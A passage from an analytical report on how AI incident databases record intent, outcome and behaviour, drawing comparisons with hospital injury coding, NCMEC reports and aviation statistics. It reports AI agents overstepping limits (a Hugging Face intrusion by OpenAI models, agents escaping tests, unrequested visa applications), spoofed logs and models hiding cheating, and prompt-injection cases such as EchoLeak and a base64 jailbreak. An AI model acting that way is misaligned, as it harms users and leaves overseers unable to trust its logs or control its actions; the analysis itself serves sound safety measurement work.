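The match is guaranteed because all these numbers come from the same patients. Applying the error rates to data from elsewhere is a harder test. Miller and colleagues cite a 2016 national sample of emergency departments in which 43 percent of firearm injuries had an assault code. Correcting that figure with the three hospitals' error rates gives 61 percent. Better sources put the share above 70 percent, so the correction removes much of the error but not all, perhaps because coders elsewhere missed even more assaults.

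A narrow range can also be misleading, as it is in the hospital data. The coders entered "undetermined" for 55 patients and conflicting codes for 8 more. Counting none of these as assaults gives 47.4 percent, and counting all of them gives 52.5 percent. The true share is at least 68 percent, far above that range, because the coders had given most of the missing assaults a definite but wrong label. The researchers could not determine the intent in 55 cases either, but these were mostly different patients, and the coders had given 51 of them a definite label.

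As with AI incidents, the errors were systematic. When the record explicitly described violence, such as a robbery or a drive-by shooting, coders still recorded 22 percent of the assaults as accidents. When the researchers had to infer an assault from circumstances, such as someone being shot while walking down the street, the figure was 35 percent.

Missing evidence can't be the main explanation, since other staff at the same hospitals did far better. Trauma registrars, whose job includes recording how an injury happened, labeled about 96 percent of assaults correctly. Records coders work mainly on billing, and the intent code doesn't affect the bill. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they had no perfect standard to check against, but when two reviewers read the same record, they disagreed on the intent in only 6 of 111 cases.

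In *EMS injury cause codes more accurate than emergency department visit ICD-10-CM codes*, Snyder, Ising and Waller (2024) found much larger errors across North Carolina. They read the ambulance records of people with gunshot wounds in 2021 and 2022, judged the intent behind each injury, and compared their judgments with the codes entered by ambulance crews and emergency departments. The table shows both studies.

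| Who assigned the code | Assaults coded as assaults (s) | Other cases coded as assaults (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Records coders, three hospitals | 66.3% | 6.7% |
| Trauma registrars, same hospitals | 95.8% | 9.3% |
| Emergency departments, North Carolina | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| Ambulance crews, North Carolina | 69.4% | 1.2% |

In the emergency departments, s exceeds f by less than 11 points, so small errors in either rate can change the corrected share a lot. These departments recorded 13.6 percent of the shootings as assaults, and the corrected share is 57 percent. Snyder and colleagues give margins of error for s and f. If another year's records had the same recorded share, the ends of those margins would produce corrected shares from 43 to 72 percent.

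The ambulance crews' figures somewhat overstate their accuracy, because the reviewers used the crews' own codes as part of their evidence. Still, the crews' mistakes were easier to allow for. They left the intent blank or entered no cause at all in 31 percent of cases, and they seldom recorded an assault when there wasn't one. An analyst can see a blank and adjust for it, but can't tell a false "accident" from a real one.

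### How a default becomes a finding

Snyder and colleagues blame the emergency departments' errors on a coding rule. Since October 2015, US hospitals have had to code a case as an accident when the record does not describe the intent. The previous system defaulted to "undetermined". Miller and colleagues doubt that the rule explains all the errors because they found a similar but weaker pattern in older records, and coders also entered accidents when the chart plainly described an attack.

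The change of rule shows how fast a default can alter the statistics. In *Interrupted time series design*, Slavova, Costich and colleagues (2018) examined monthly Kentucky hospital records of all kinds of injuries. They estimated that when the new system began, the share coded as unintentional jumped by 3.3 percentage points and the share coded as undetermined fell by 3.4 points, although accidents had not suddenly become more common. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends*, a study of young adults in 12 states, found that the unintentional share rose by 1.1 points in the first month and the assault share fell by 1.0.

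In Miller and colleagues' gunshot data, 77.0 percent of assaults were correctly identified in the older records, which came from two of the three hospitals, and 66.3 percent in the newer ones. If nothing else had changed, that drop would have reduced the recorded share of assaults from about 55 to 47 percent, which a reader could have mistaken for a fall in violence.

CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the US public health agency's instructions for the coding year that began in October, still tell coders to enter unknown intent as accidental. Coders may enter "undetermined" only if the record specifies that nobody can determine the intent. For firearm injuries, they may now also look for evidence of intent in notes by clinicians other than the provider responsible for the patient's diagnosis.

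CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Meeting* (2024) considered two other defaults for firearm injuries: assault and undetermined. Miller and colleagues favor assault because it is the most likely intent. Snyder and colleagues object that only about half of the shootings in their statewide data were assaults, so this default would replace one error with another. They add that it could increase the stigma on communities that already suffer most from gun violence.

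"Undetermined" is the better default for statistics. It leaves analysts with a wider range, but they can still apply their own assumption and show what difference it makes. If coders record cases with missing evidence as accidents or assaults by default, analysts can't separate the guesses from the findings.

AI incident records need the same protection. Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional, which is close to the hospitals' rule. This is reasonable in a study that needs clear examples of malicious use, but a database that did the same would undercount attackers who hid their purpose well.

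### When a biased trend is still readable

Unknown intent may matter little to someone who only wants to know whether malicious incidents are becoming more common. If a database always misses the same proportion of them, its figures will be too low every year but may still show correctly whether such incidents are rising or falling.

The reply is correct under one condition. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on computer-designed drugs, shows what happens when a classifier with the same error rates labels two groups. The false positives contribute the same constant to both recorded shares, so it disappears when the analyst subtracts one from the other:

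p₂ − p₁ = (s − f)(π₂ − π₁)

As long as s and f stay the same and s is larger than f, the recorded share rises when the true share rises, but by less. With s at 60 percent and f at 5 percent, an increase in the true share from 40 to 50 percent appears as an increase from 27 to 32.5 percent. An analyst can tell whether the true share rose or fell without knowing either error rate, but needs good reason to believe that both have stayed the same.

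The condition can easily fail. In that example, a fall in sensitivity from 60 to 49 percent would hide the whole increase, and a larger fall would make it look like a decline. Sensitivity could change that much if a database adopted a new rule or model, or if attackers learned to hide their purpose.

MIT's tracker now labels about half of all incidents intentional, up from 42 percent in earlier counts, but the labeling program changed in between. If the true share had been 50 percent all along, and both programs had mislabeled 5 percent of unintentional incidents as intentional, the increase could have come entirely from the new program recognizing 95 percent of intentional incidents instead of 79 percent.

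Existing tests do not show whether language models have stable error rates when they code incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compared one run of one model with human raters, so it did not test whether the model would repeat its answers or whether another model would agree.

A database's maintainers can check part of this whenever they change its rules or model, by having the new coder label a fixed set of old incidents and comparing the results. If the coder is a program, it can relabel the entire archive with little effort, so that every year has labels from the same coder. When Pinterest's figures move unexpectedly, its staff similarly rerun the labeling on the same content and send the most influential cases to experts before they accept the change as real.

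Relabeling incidents with the same program can't correct for changes in the evidence. If attackers conceal their intent better in 2027 than they did in 2025, or if reporters become quicker to suspect malicious intent, the program will have different error rates for the two years. Detecting this difference would require investigating a random sample of incidents from each year to establish what the people involved intended.

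## What each scheme can show about trends

The number of malicious incidents in a database could rise just because people are using AI more or journalists are reporting more of the harm, even if every label were correct. Counts based on behavior or outcome have the same problem.

### How a count can rise while AI gets safer

Three quantities determine how many incidents a database records:

recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded

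In this invented example, use doubles, the harm rate falls by a quarter and recording improves by a fifth.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of a system | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | +100% |
| Harmful incidents per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.75 | −25% |
| Incidents that occur | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Chance that the database records an incident | 10% | 12% | +20% |
| Incidents recorded | 100 | 180 | +80% |

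The database shows an 80 percent increase. Someone planning help for victims needs to know that harm grew by 50 percent, and an engineer testing a safeguard needs to know that each use became 25 percent less likely to cause harm, but the count alone doesn't show either.

Changes in recording can alter a count by far more than a fifth. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), online platforms sent it 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after a new law made these reports mandatory. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law, and trafficking itself is very unlikely to have become twelve times as common in two years. Counts of AI incidents could jump similarly in 2027, when New York and Illinois start requiring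 reports.

### Separating harm from use

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues propose an alternative to relying on raw counts. The group, which includes several people behind the AI Incident Database and MIT's tracker, estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and then compares how fast each has grown.

An analyst starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For example, the analyst would ask "Among US adults who receive a phone call in a cloned voice, how many lose money per year?" rather than "Is AI fraud getting worse?"

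The analyst then looks for the best available evidence. An authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports, gives the most confidence. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that fails, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Incident databases usually supply only a minimum, since the true amount of harm can't be lower than the amount they correctly recorded.

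The two trends together place the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure falling | Harm per unit of exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the question is "unclassifiable". This result is useful because a regulator can see from it which data to collect. A harm labeled "mitigating" can still be growing in total, because exposure may rise faster than the harm rate falls.

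In the main case study, Mengesha and colleagues estimate the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when an American sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Nobody publishes that number, so they calculated it from other figures. OpenAI had said that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published test results, from which the researchers estimated that its default model responded badly about 60 percent of the time until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that. They applied the share of users and the rates of bad responses to all chatbots.

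| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The result is "mitigating". To account for uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulated many combinations. "Mitigating" got a weight of 58.6 percent, "unclassifiable" 31.6 percent and "escalating" 9.8 percent.

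The direction of the trend is more certain than those weights suggest. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of bad responses. A mistake in the number of users would therefore affect both figures and cancel out of the rate. The bigger weakness is that the estimate applies OpenAI's results to other companies' chatbots. But even if other chatbots handled 40 percent of the conversations and still responded badly 60 percent of the time in 2025, the overall share of bad responses would be 0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 60, or about 44 percent, which is still an improvement on 2024.

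The researchers estimate that US chatbot users grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Multiplying these figures by 0.15 percent and by the share of bad responses gives roughly 31,000 bad conversations a week at the start and 29,000 at the end. On these assumptions, the annual total was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but the annual totals hide the weekly number's fall back to about its starting level by December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

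Incident databases alone would have given a very different impression. A search of the OECD's monitor found 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and stories about the problem in general, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The method works best when both numbers come from good measurements. US regulators require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, and the reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 percent in this case. The count is based on outcomes, so it requires no judgment about anyone's purpose.

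### Why attacks are harder to measure

The same method fails for most of the deliberate harms that Mengesha and colleagues applied it to. They could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies or deepfake scams. Mileage is a reasonable measure of how many chances self-driving cars have to crash, but attackers choose their targets and don't announce how many they have tried, and failed attacks often go unreported.

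In the invoice fraud, exposure could mean the number of companies with a telephone. That figure is easy to find but hardly changes from year to year, so any increase in fraud would look like an increase in danger per company. The number of calls made with cloned voices would be a much better measure, but nobody has that number. The researchers could classify voice-clone fraud only by using the kind of figure that is easy to find, which they consider weak.

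Victims' reports aren't a reliable substitute. In Verizon's data on breaches at financial and insurance companies, the total rose from 927 to 1,300 between the two periods, while the number at large companies fell from 117 to 50. The researchers attributed the drop mostly to noise and to changes in who contributes data to Verizon. An analyst looking only at large companies could have concluded that attackers were giving up.

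Better data on attempts would help more than better intent labels. Banks and phone companies could count the cloned-voice calls they stop, and AI companies could publish the number of requests they block along with the number they check. These counts would help show whether a rise in successful fraud came from more attempts or from a higher success rate.

### Is a growing share of incidents intentional?

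The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents labeled intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share caused by people rather than AI systems also rose, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell.

The intentional share of incidents can rise without any additional attacks. If a database has 40 intentional and 60 unintentional incidents one year, and 40 of each the next, the intentional share goes from 40 to 50 percent. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022, much faster than incidents overall, so a drop in other incidents can't fully explain the rise in the intentional share. But reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, which would have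 pushed the share up further.

Several explanations for the trend are compatible with the published figures, and each would need different data to test it.

| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| A larger proportion of users have harmful aims | Attempted attacks per million uses of the same tools |
| More people use deepfake tools, and the same proportion abuse them | Yearly usage figures for voice, image and video generators |
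| Journalists report deliberate harm more often | Fraud records from banks and police, compared with news coverage |
| Contributors submit more stories about scams | The trend without the most active contributors, and in other databases |
| Newer incidents are easier to recognize as intentional | A thorough investigation of a random sample from each year |

The spread of deepfake tools probably accounts for much of the rise. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, after a sharp increase since 2022. These tools are well suited to impersonating people, so their spread would produce more fraud even if the proportion of users with bad intentions never changed. The increase in harm would be real, but it wouldn't be evidence that people had become more malicious.

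Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer scrutiny of AI by the press. Reporters probably prefer stories with an attacker, and if so, that scrutiny would also raise the share of incidents classed as intentional.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, of which 4,932 (84 percent) came from 123 named people. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database has a leaderboard to encourage contributors. If two or three of the most active contributors became interested in deepfake scams, they could noticeably change the mix of recorded incidents. The maintainers could easily check for this effect by recalculating the trend without each of the top contributors in turn.

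Comparing databases would be another check. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools records from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, and uses a language model to group records of the same event. If the intentional share also rose in the pooled records, the contributors to one database would be a less likely cause. The comparison couldn't rule out a change in news coverage, because all three collections depend on it. The pooling method keeps doubtful matches separate because a wrong match would erase an incident. This is sensible for finding incidents, but it could leave duplicate records of widely reported frauds.

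MIT applied its labeling program to the whole archive, so a change in the program probably isn't the cause this time. The program may still identify deepfake scams more reliably than other deliberate harms. If it does, an increase in scams would make its intent labels more complete.

The trend is also narrower than "intentional" suggests. In an earlier set of figures from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Very few recent ones were cyberattacks, so readers would learn little from MIT's trend about whether hackers are using AI more. Publishing the intentional share with and without fraud would help readers see how much of the trend comes from fraud.

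### A million reports with the wrong meaning

A count that leaves out intent can still mislead. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the problem grew more than twentyfold from 2024 to 2025.

But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division, which had been scanning its training data for copies of known abuse images so that it could remove them. Amazon said none of the material it reported was AI-generated. Its scans used a deliberately broad threshold that produced many false matches, so some of the reports probably didn't concern abuse images.

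In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn traces the confusion to a checkbox labeled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) Companies used the box for several different things, including newly generated images, attempts to obtain them, and old images found in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in NCMEC's figures for the first half of 2025. The New York Times presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. The public did not learn what Amazon's reports meant until January 2026.

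NCMEC's later breakdown of the remaining reports is much more useful:

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Known or suspected abuse images in training data (other companies) | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate them from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users altering or otherwise using an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
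| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000+ |

The second, third and fourth rows add up to about 182,000 reports of offenders using AI, or 12 percent of the 1.5 million. If all the unclear reports also involved offenders using AI, the total would be about 315,000. NCMEC gives no such breakdown for 2024, so nobody can calculate from these figures how fast offenders' use of AI grew.

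Other data do suggest growth. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that tracks child sexual abuse images, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That count also depends on how hard the foundation's analysts look, but Amazon's scans can't explain the increase.

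Companies also miss many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. The reporting system therefore exaggerated one part of the problem and understated another. Pfefferkorn asked for a form with separate options for the different roles AI can play. NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year update but could publish only what companies chose to tell it.

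### What counts as one incident?

Outcome and behavior counts also depend on how an editor divides events. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a repeat of the same failure is a new incident. For example, Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications to a government website. A database could count one incident, two (one for each month in which the model submitted applications) or 20. Any of these is defensible, but a switch from one rule to another would look like a change in how models behave.

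The OECD's monitor unintentionally splits some events into separate incidents. Its software groups news stories within a rolling four-day window, so a story that appears a week later may be counted separately. Court cases and investigations keep an event in the news for months, so an increase in lawsuits could raise the number of recorded harms without any new harm.

Booth found that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown developer, so the behavior in those incidents can't be counted by product. A company's tools may appear in few records because they are safer or because their users are harder to trace.

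### Counting techniques instead of attackers

A count of incidents based on what an AI system did can remain accurate after a correction about who was responsible. The Hugging Face intrusion would have stayed in a count of credential thefts after OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. An editor would have had to remove it from a count of malicious attacks, and any chart of that count published before the announcement would have been wrong.

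Counts of banned accounts have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how much effort a company puts into enforcement. Suppose a company bans 400 accounts for hacking in one year, doubles its team of investigators and bans 800 the next. The number of attackers may not have changed. If the larger team finds the same mix of users, the share of banned accounts that used a particular technique will stay about the same, so shares are more informative than totals.

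The mix may change, however, because a larger team has time for subtler cases, which may involve more advanced techniques. This is another reason for caution about the trends in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. A company could reduce the problem by examining a random sample of all accounts every year with the same amount of effort. It would find few attackers, but a change in their number would be better evidence of a trend.

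Technique categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Revising the categories keeps them useful, but counts from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. Maintainers should therefore classify some incidents under both versions, as they should when they change the labeling program.

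### What only an intent field can show

Counts of behavior and outcomes can miss changes that only an intent field would show. Suppose AI agents break into 100 companies in one year and 100 in the next, using the same techniques and causing the same losses. Those counts would be the same for both years, even if most of the agents in the first year had escaped from tests and most in the second were working for criminals.

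| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions by AI agents | 100 | 100 |
| No person intended an attack | 60 | 15 |
| A person intended an attack | 15 | 60 |
| Undetermined | 25 | 25 |

Only the intent field shows the shift. The behavior-based and outcome-based series are flat, so a government that relied on them would see no reason to change its policy. It might keep improving the containment of tests when it should be helping companies identify criminal customers.

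The shift is also visible despite the undetermined cases. Depending on how many of those were attacks, between 15 and 40 percent of the intrusions were deliberate in the first year and between 60 and 85 percent in the second. The ranges don't overlap, so the increase is real as long as the definite labels are broadly correct. If the second year had 30 confirmed attacks instead, with the same number undetermined, its range would be 30 to 55 percent. That overlaps with the first year's range, so the share might not have risen. An intent field can therefore show a large shift from accident to attack, but it may not show whether a small one occurred.

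### How aviation treats deliberate acts

US aviation statistics have long had to combine accidents and attacks. In its airline figures for 1992 to 2011, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, includes suicide, sabotage and terrorism in its accident totals but excludes them from its accident rates. The NTSB's *Aviation Statistical Reports* marks the affected years with an asterisk.

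The choice makes a large difference for 2001. The table lists six fatal accidents that year, four of them the September 11 hijackings, and about 10.95 million departures.

| Fatal accidents per 100,000 departures | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate acts excluded (published rate) | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Deliberate acts included | 0.026 | 0.055 |

Flying became safer in 2001 according to the published accident rate, which excludes the hijackings, but twice as dangerous if they are included. The published rate is better for judging maintenance and pilot training, which had nothing to do with the hijackings. A passenger who wanted to know the chance of dying on a flight would need the rate that includes them. The table gives the number of accidents and departures, so anyone can calculate both rates.

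The convention isn't universal. For private and other noncommercial flying, an older NTSB table leaves suicides, sabotage and stolen aircraft out of the rates, whereas the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. General Aviation Safety Data* includes them. The choice hardly affects those rates, since only three of the roughly 1,600 accidents in both tables for 2004 were in these categories. But MIT labels about half of AI incidents intentional, so leaving those out would roughly halve the total.

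Aviation investigators can't always establish intent, even though they can examine wreckage, recordings and a pilot's medical history. Mortimer (2004) cites a review of 415 crashes of light aircraft in Britain. Three were clearly suicides, and investigators could not rule out suicide in seven others. The share of deliberate crashes was therefore between 0.7 and 2.4 percent. An AI incident database that adopted the NTSB's approach would need a third rate for undetermined cases, or at least a count of them beside the other two rates, so that readers could see how much a trend depended on how the editors had classified those cases.

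## What a record must hold for safety learning

Two crashes of the same self-driving car can count as one type of accident, even though one began with unexpected braking and the other with a misread stop sign. That may be good enough for tracking trends, but an engineer trying to prevent the next crash has to know whether the car failed to notice something or misunderstood what it noticed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes this example from Paeth and colleagues and sets out what evidence would answer such questions for AI agents.

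### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of cause in incidents involving AI agents. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organization's practices to one person's mistake.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Evidence that helps to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | Those instructions, logs from the surrounding software, records of recent changes |
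| Contextual factors | The task, the tools the agent could use, the information it received | The user's prompts, web pages and emails the agent read, tool versions and error messages |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out an action properly | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

"Cognitive errors" are flaws visible in an agent's output, and the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. A coding assistant adding subscription payments to a website might fail to use existing payment code, fail to account for monthly renewals, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. The website's owner might report only that payments don't work, but each mistake needs a different fix.

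Transcripts often don't show the cause of an incident. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A reader of those conversations could see what had gone wrong but not why. The cause was a change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that its developer, xAI, supplied with every conversation.

The model's reasoning and actions are the most widely useful evidence because they help test all three kinds of cause. But written reasoning does not always match the process that produced an answer, and developers who penalize a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Logs can also be false. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore need a copy of the log that the agent could not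 edit.

Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer should report from what it should keep. The report would include the exact model version, its settings, the tools it used and the relevant parts of the logs, without sensitive details. The developer would keep the complete logs and its records of changes to the system, and would arrange secure access to the same model version so that investigators could rerun a serious incident.

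METR would go further for the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have done something worse under other conditions, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. Investigators would also check whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. They would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

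Ezell and colleagues' three categories don't record what an attacker wanted. They treat an email with malicious instructions as part of the information the agent received, like an outdated document. When a user gets a forbidden answer by writing the request in base64, a simple encoding of text, Ezell and colleagues classify the result as a failure of understanding, because the model did not recognize the request as malicious. A developer can learn from this what to repair, but not whether anyone will try to get around the repair.

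### Six mechanisms and their remedies

In her CSET study, Hoffmann derives six "mechanisms of harm" from more than 200 incidents. Three of the mechanisms are intentional and three are unintentional, and she argues that they call for different remedies.

| Mechanism | Example | Remedies she discusses |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | | |
| Harm by design | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent | Bans, or strict rules and oversight where society accepts the harm, as in defense |
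| Misuse | Forum users who made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices | Limits on outputs, restricted access, testing for possible abuse |
| Attacks on AI systems | Prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards | Backup safeguards, on the assumption that some parts will fail |
| **Unintentional** | | |
| AI failures | Software that miscalculated home care for disabled people in Arkansas | Testing, standards, a way to challenge decisions |
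| Failures of human oversight | Reviewers who accepted implausible accusations of cheating | Better interfaces and working conditions for reviewers |
| Integration harm | Starbucks scheduling software that gave workers unpredictable hours | An assessment of likely effects before deployment |

The cheating case shows why a record of model behavior is not always enough. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had taken an English test for somebody else, and over three years the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. ETS required two employees to agree before it declared a result invalid, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government canceled visas based on those decisions. More accurate software would have helped, but so would a manager who asked whether nearly every candidate could be cheating. A record limited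 to the software's output would not show the need for the second remedy.

Hoffmann's mechanisms are more useful for choosing a remedy than the division between intentional and unintentional harm. The harm was unintentional in both the Arkansas and Starbucks cases. The Arkansas software contained errors, but the Starbucks software did what the company wanted, so testing it for malfunctions would not have made workers' schedules regular.

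Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database because the original incidents were not randomly selected. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200. In 48 others, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or used one built to cause harm. The distinction matters because restrictions on ordinary models would do little to stop a developer who wants to cause harm.

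In those 48 cases, the user meant harm whichever mechanism applied. Investigators mainly lacked information about which model the user had and what its developer had built it for. Better tracing of models would therefore settle many of these cases without new evidence about the user.

### One leak, with and without an attacker

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the problem, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues conclude from the public information that the software around the model detected neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognized them as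 malicious and followed them anyway.

The same leak can happen without an attacker. A supplier might write "please send all open contracts to the address below", intending the message for a human employee, and the assistant might obey. In both cases, the assistant treats text in an email as a command and sends private data outside the company. Someone who knew only this behavior could identify the safeguards to repair, which are the checks on incoming text and outgoing data.

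Intent matters when the developer chooses how to repair a failure. Suppose a new filter catches 95 percent of emails that would cause a leak. If 20 harmless emails a year would cause accidental leaks without the filter, about one will still get through. But an attacker can keep rewriting the message. If each of 50 versions has an independent 5 percent chance of passing the filter, there is a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent, chance that at least one will pass. The attacker could then send that version to other companies.

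A filter might therefore be acceptable for accidents but inadequate for attacks, where it would be safer to limit what the assistant can send, whatever it has read. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) recommends this approach to hidden instructions in general, because a model that follows them gives a fluent, confident answer and monitoring software detects nothing unusual.

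The intent behind one recorded incident doesn't reliably predict who will exploit the same flaw next. Researchers found EchoLeak, so a database would be correct to mark their intent as harmless. But a developer who concluded from that label that a simple filter was enough would be making a serious mistake, because criminals can read about the same vulnerability. When choosing a fix, the developer should ask whether anyone could gain from exploiting the flaw, regardless of what the first person wanted.

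Knowing an attacker's purpose helps more when the attacker is likely to return. A spy who wants one ministry's files will probably look for another way in after a fix, while a thief looking for easy money may move on to another company.

### When one label has to do several jobs

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, the study of 6,639 incidents mentioned earlier, uses categories that mix purpose with behavior. It takes 6,297 incidents from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from the AIAAIC repository. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately read each description and chose one of 20 security risks or "out of scope". The researchers recorded whether all three, two or none of the models agreed.

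A human reviewer labeled 1,200 of the incidents before seeing the models' answers, and 75 percent of these labels differed from the models' consensus. After seeing the answers, the reviewer still overruled the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46 percent. The reviewer may have moved closer to the consensus because the answers revealed things they had missed, or simply because the answers influenced them. Because there was only one reviewer, nobody can tell how often two people would have agreed. In a separate test on 46 incidents another group had collected, the classification matched only 26 percent of the existing labels.

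Some categories were much harder than others. The table gives precision, the share of incidents with a label that really belonged under it.

| Category | Precision | Often confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (text that overrides a model's instructions) | 93% | – |
| Cross-modal safety bypass (evading safeguards through images, video or audio) | 44% | Misinformation, weaponized abuse |
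| Hidden context exposure (revealing a model's hidden instructions) | 31% | Prompt injection |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and searches text as numbers) | 13% | Data and model poisoning |

A deepfake video that spreads political lies can fit three categories. It is misinformation because of its content, "weaponized abuse" because of its maker's purpose, and a cross-modal bypass if it got past a safeguard as video. A coder who has to choose one category must leave out two facts, and different coders will leave out different ones. With separate fields for content, purpose and route, the coder could record all three.

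Separate fields would not prevent every confusion between categories. An attacker may expose a model's hidden instructions and then use them to write a better prompt injection, so a coder needs to be able to enter both actions in order. Vector weaknesses and data poisoning are both technical categories, so resolving confusion between them probably requires a clearer definition or better evidence.

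The study also reports a kappa of 0.20, which measures agreement between a ranking of the risks by about 29 practitioners and a ranking based on the incidents, not agreement between coders. Prompt injection came first in the practitioners' ranking and twelfth in the incident-based one. On RockCyber, one of the researchers attributes part of the gap to what vulnerability databases collect. They list flaws in particular versions of particular products, but in a prompt injection the model may be working as built while relying on untrusted text. A record designed for safety learning therefore can't be limited to incidents that involve a product flaw.

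### A record with separate fields

A better record would have separate entries for observed behavior, outcome, the state of the safeguards, the actors, their inferred intent, and a dated history of revisions. Security researchers and terrorism scholars have already tried much of this design.

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is a scheme for describing security breaches. Verizon, which uses it for its yearly breach report, lists seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. VERIS's *Actor Variables* attaches motive to the actor rather than the action, so an outsider and an employee involved in the same breach can have different motives. It provides the value "NA" for an unintentional action.

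An example record in *Topic Specific Guidance* describes a lost laptop that held personal data on 16 people. It lists the action as an error and the actor as an employee with the motive "NA". Nobody knew whether anyone had read the data, so the disclosure field contains "Potentially". An AI incident record could likewise list known harm and possible harm separately.

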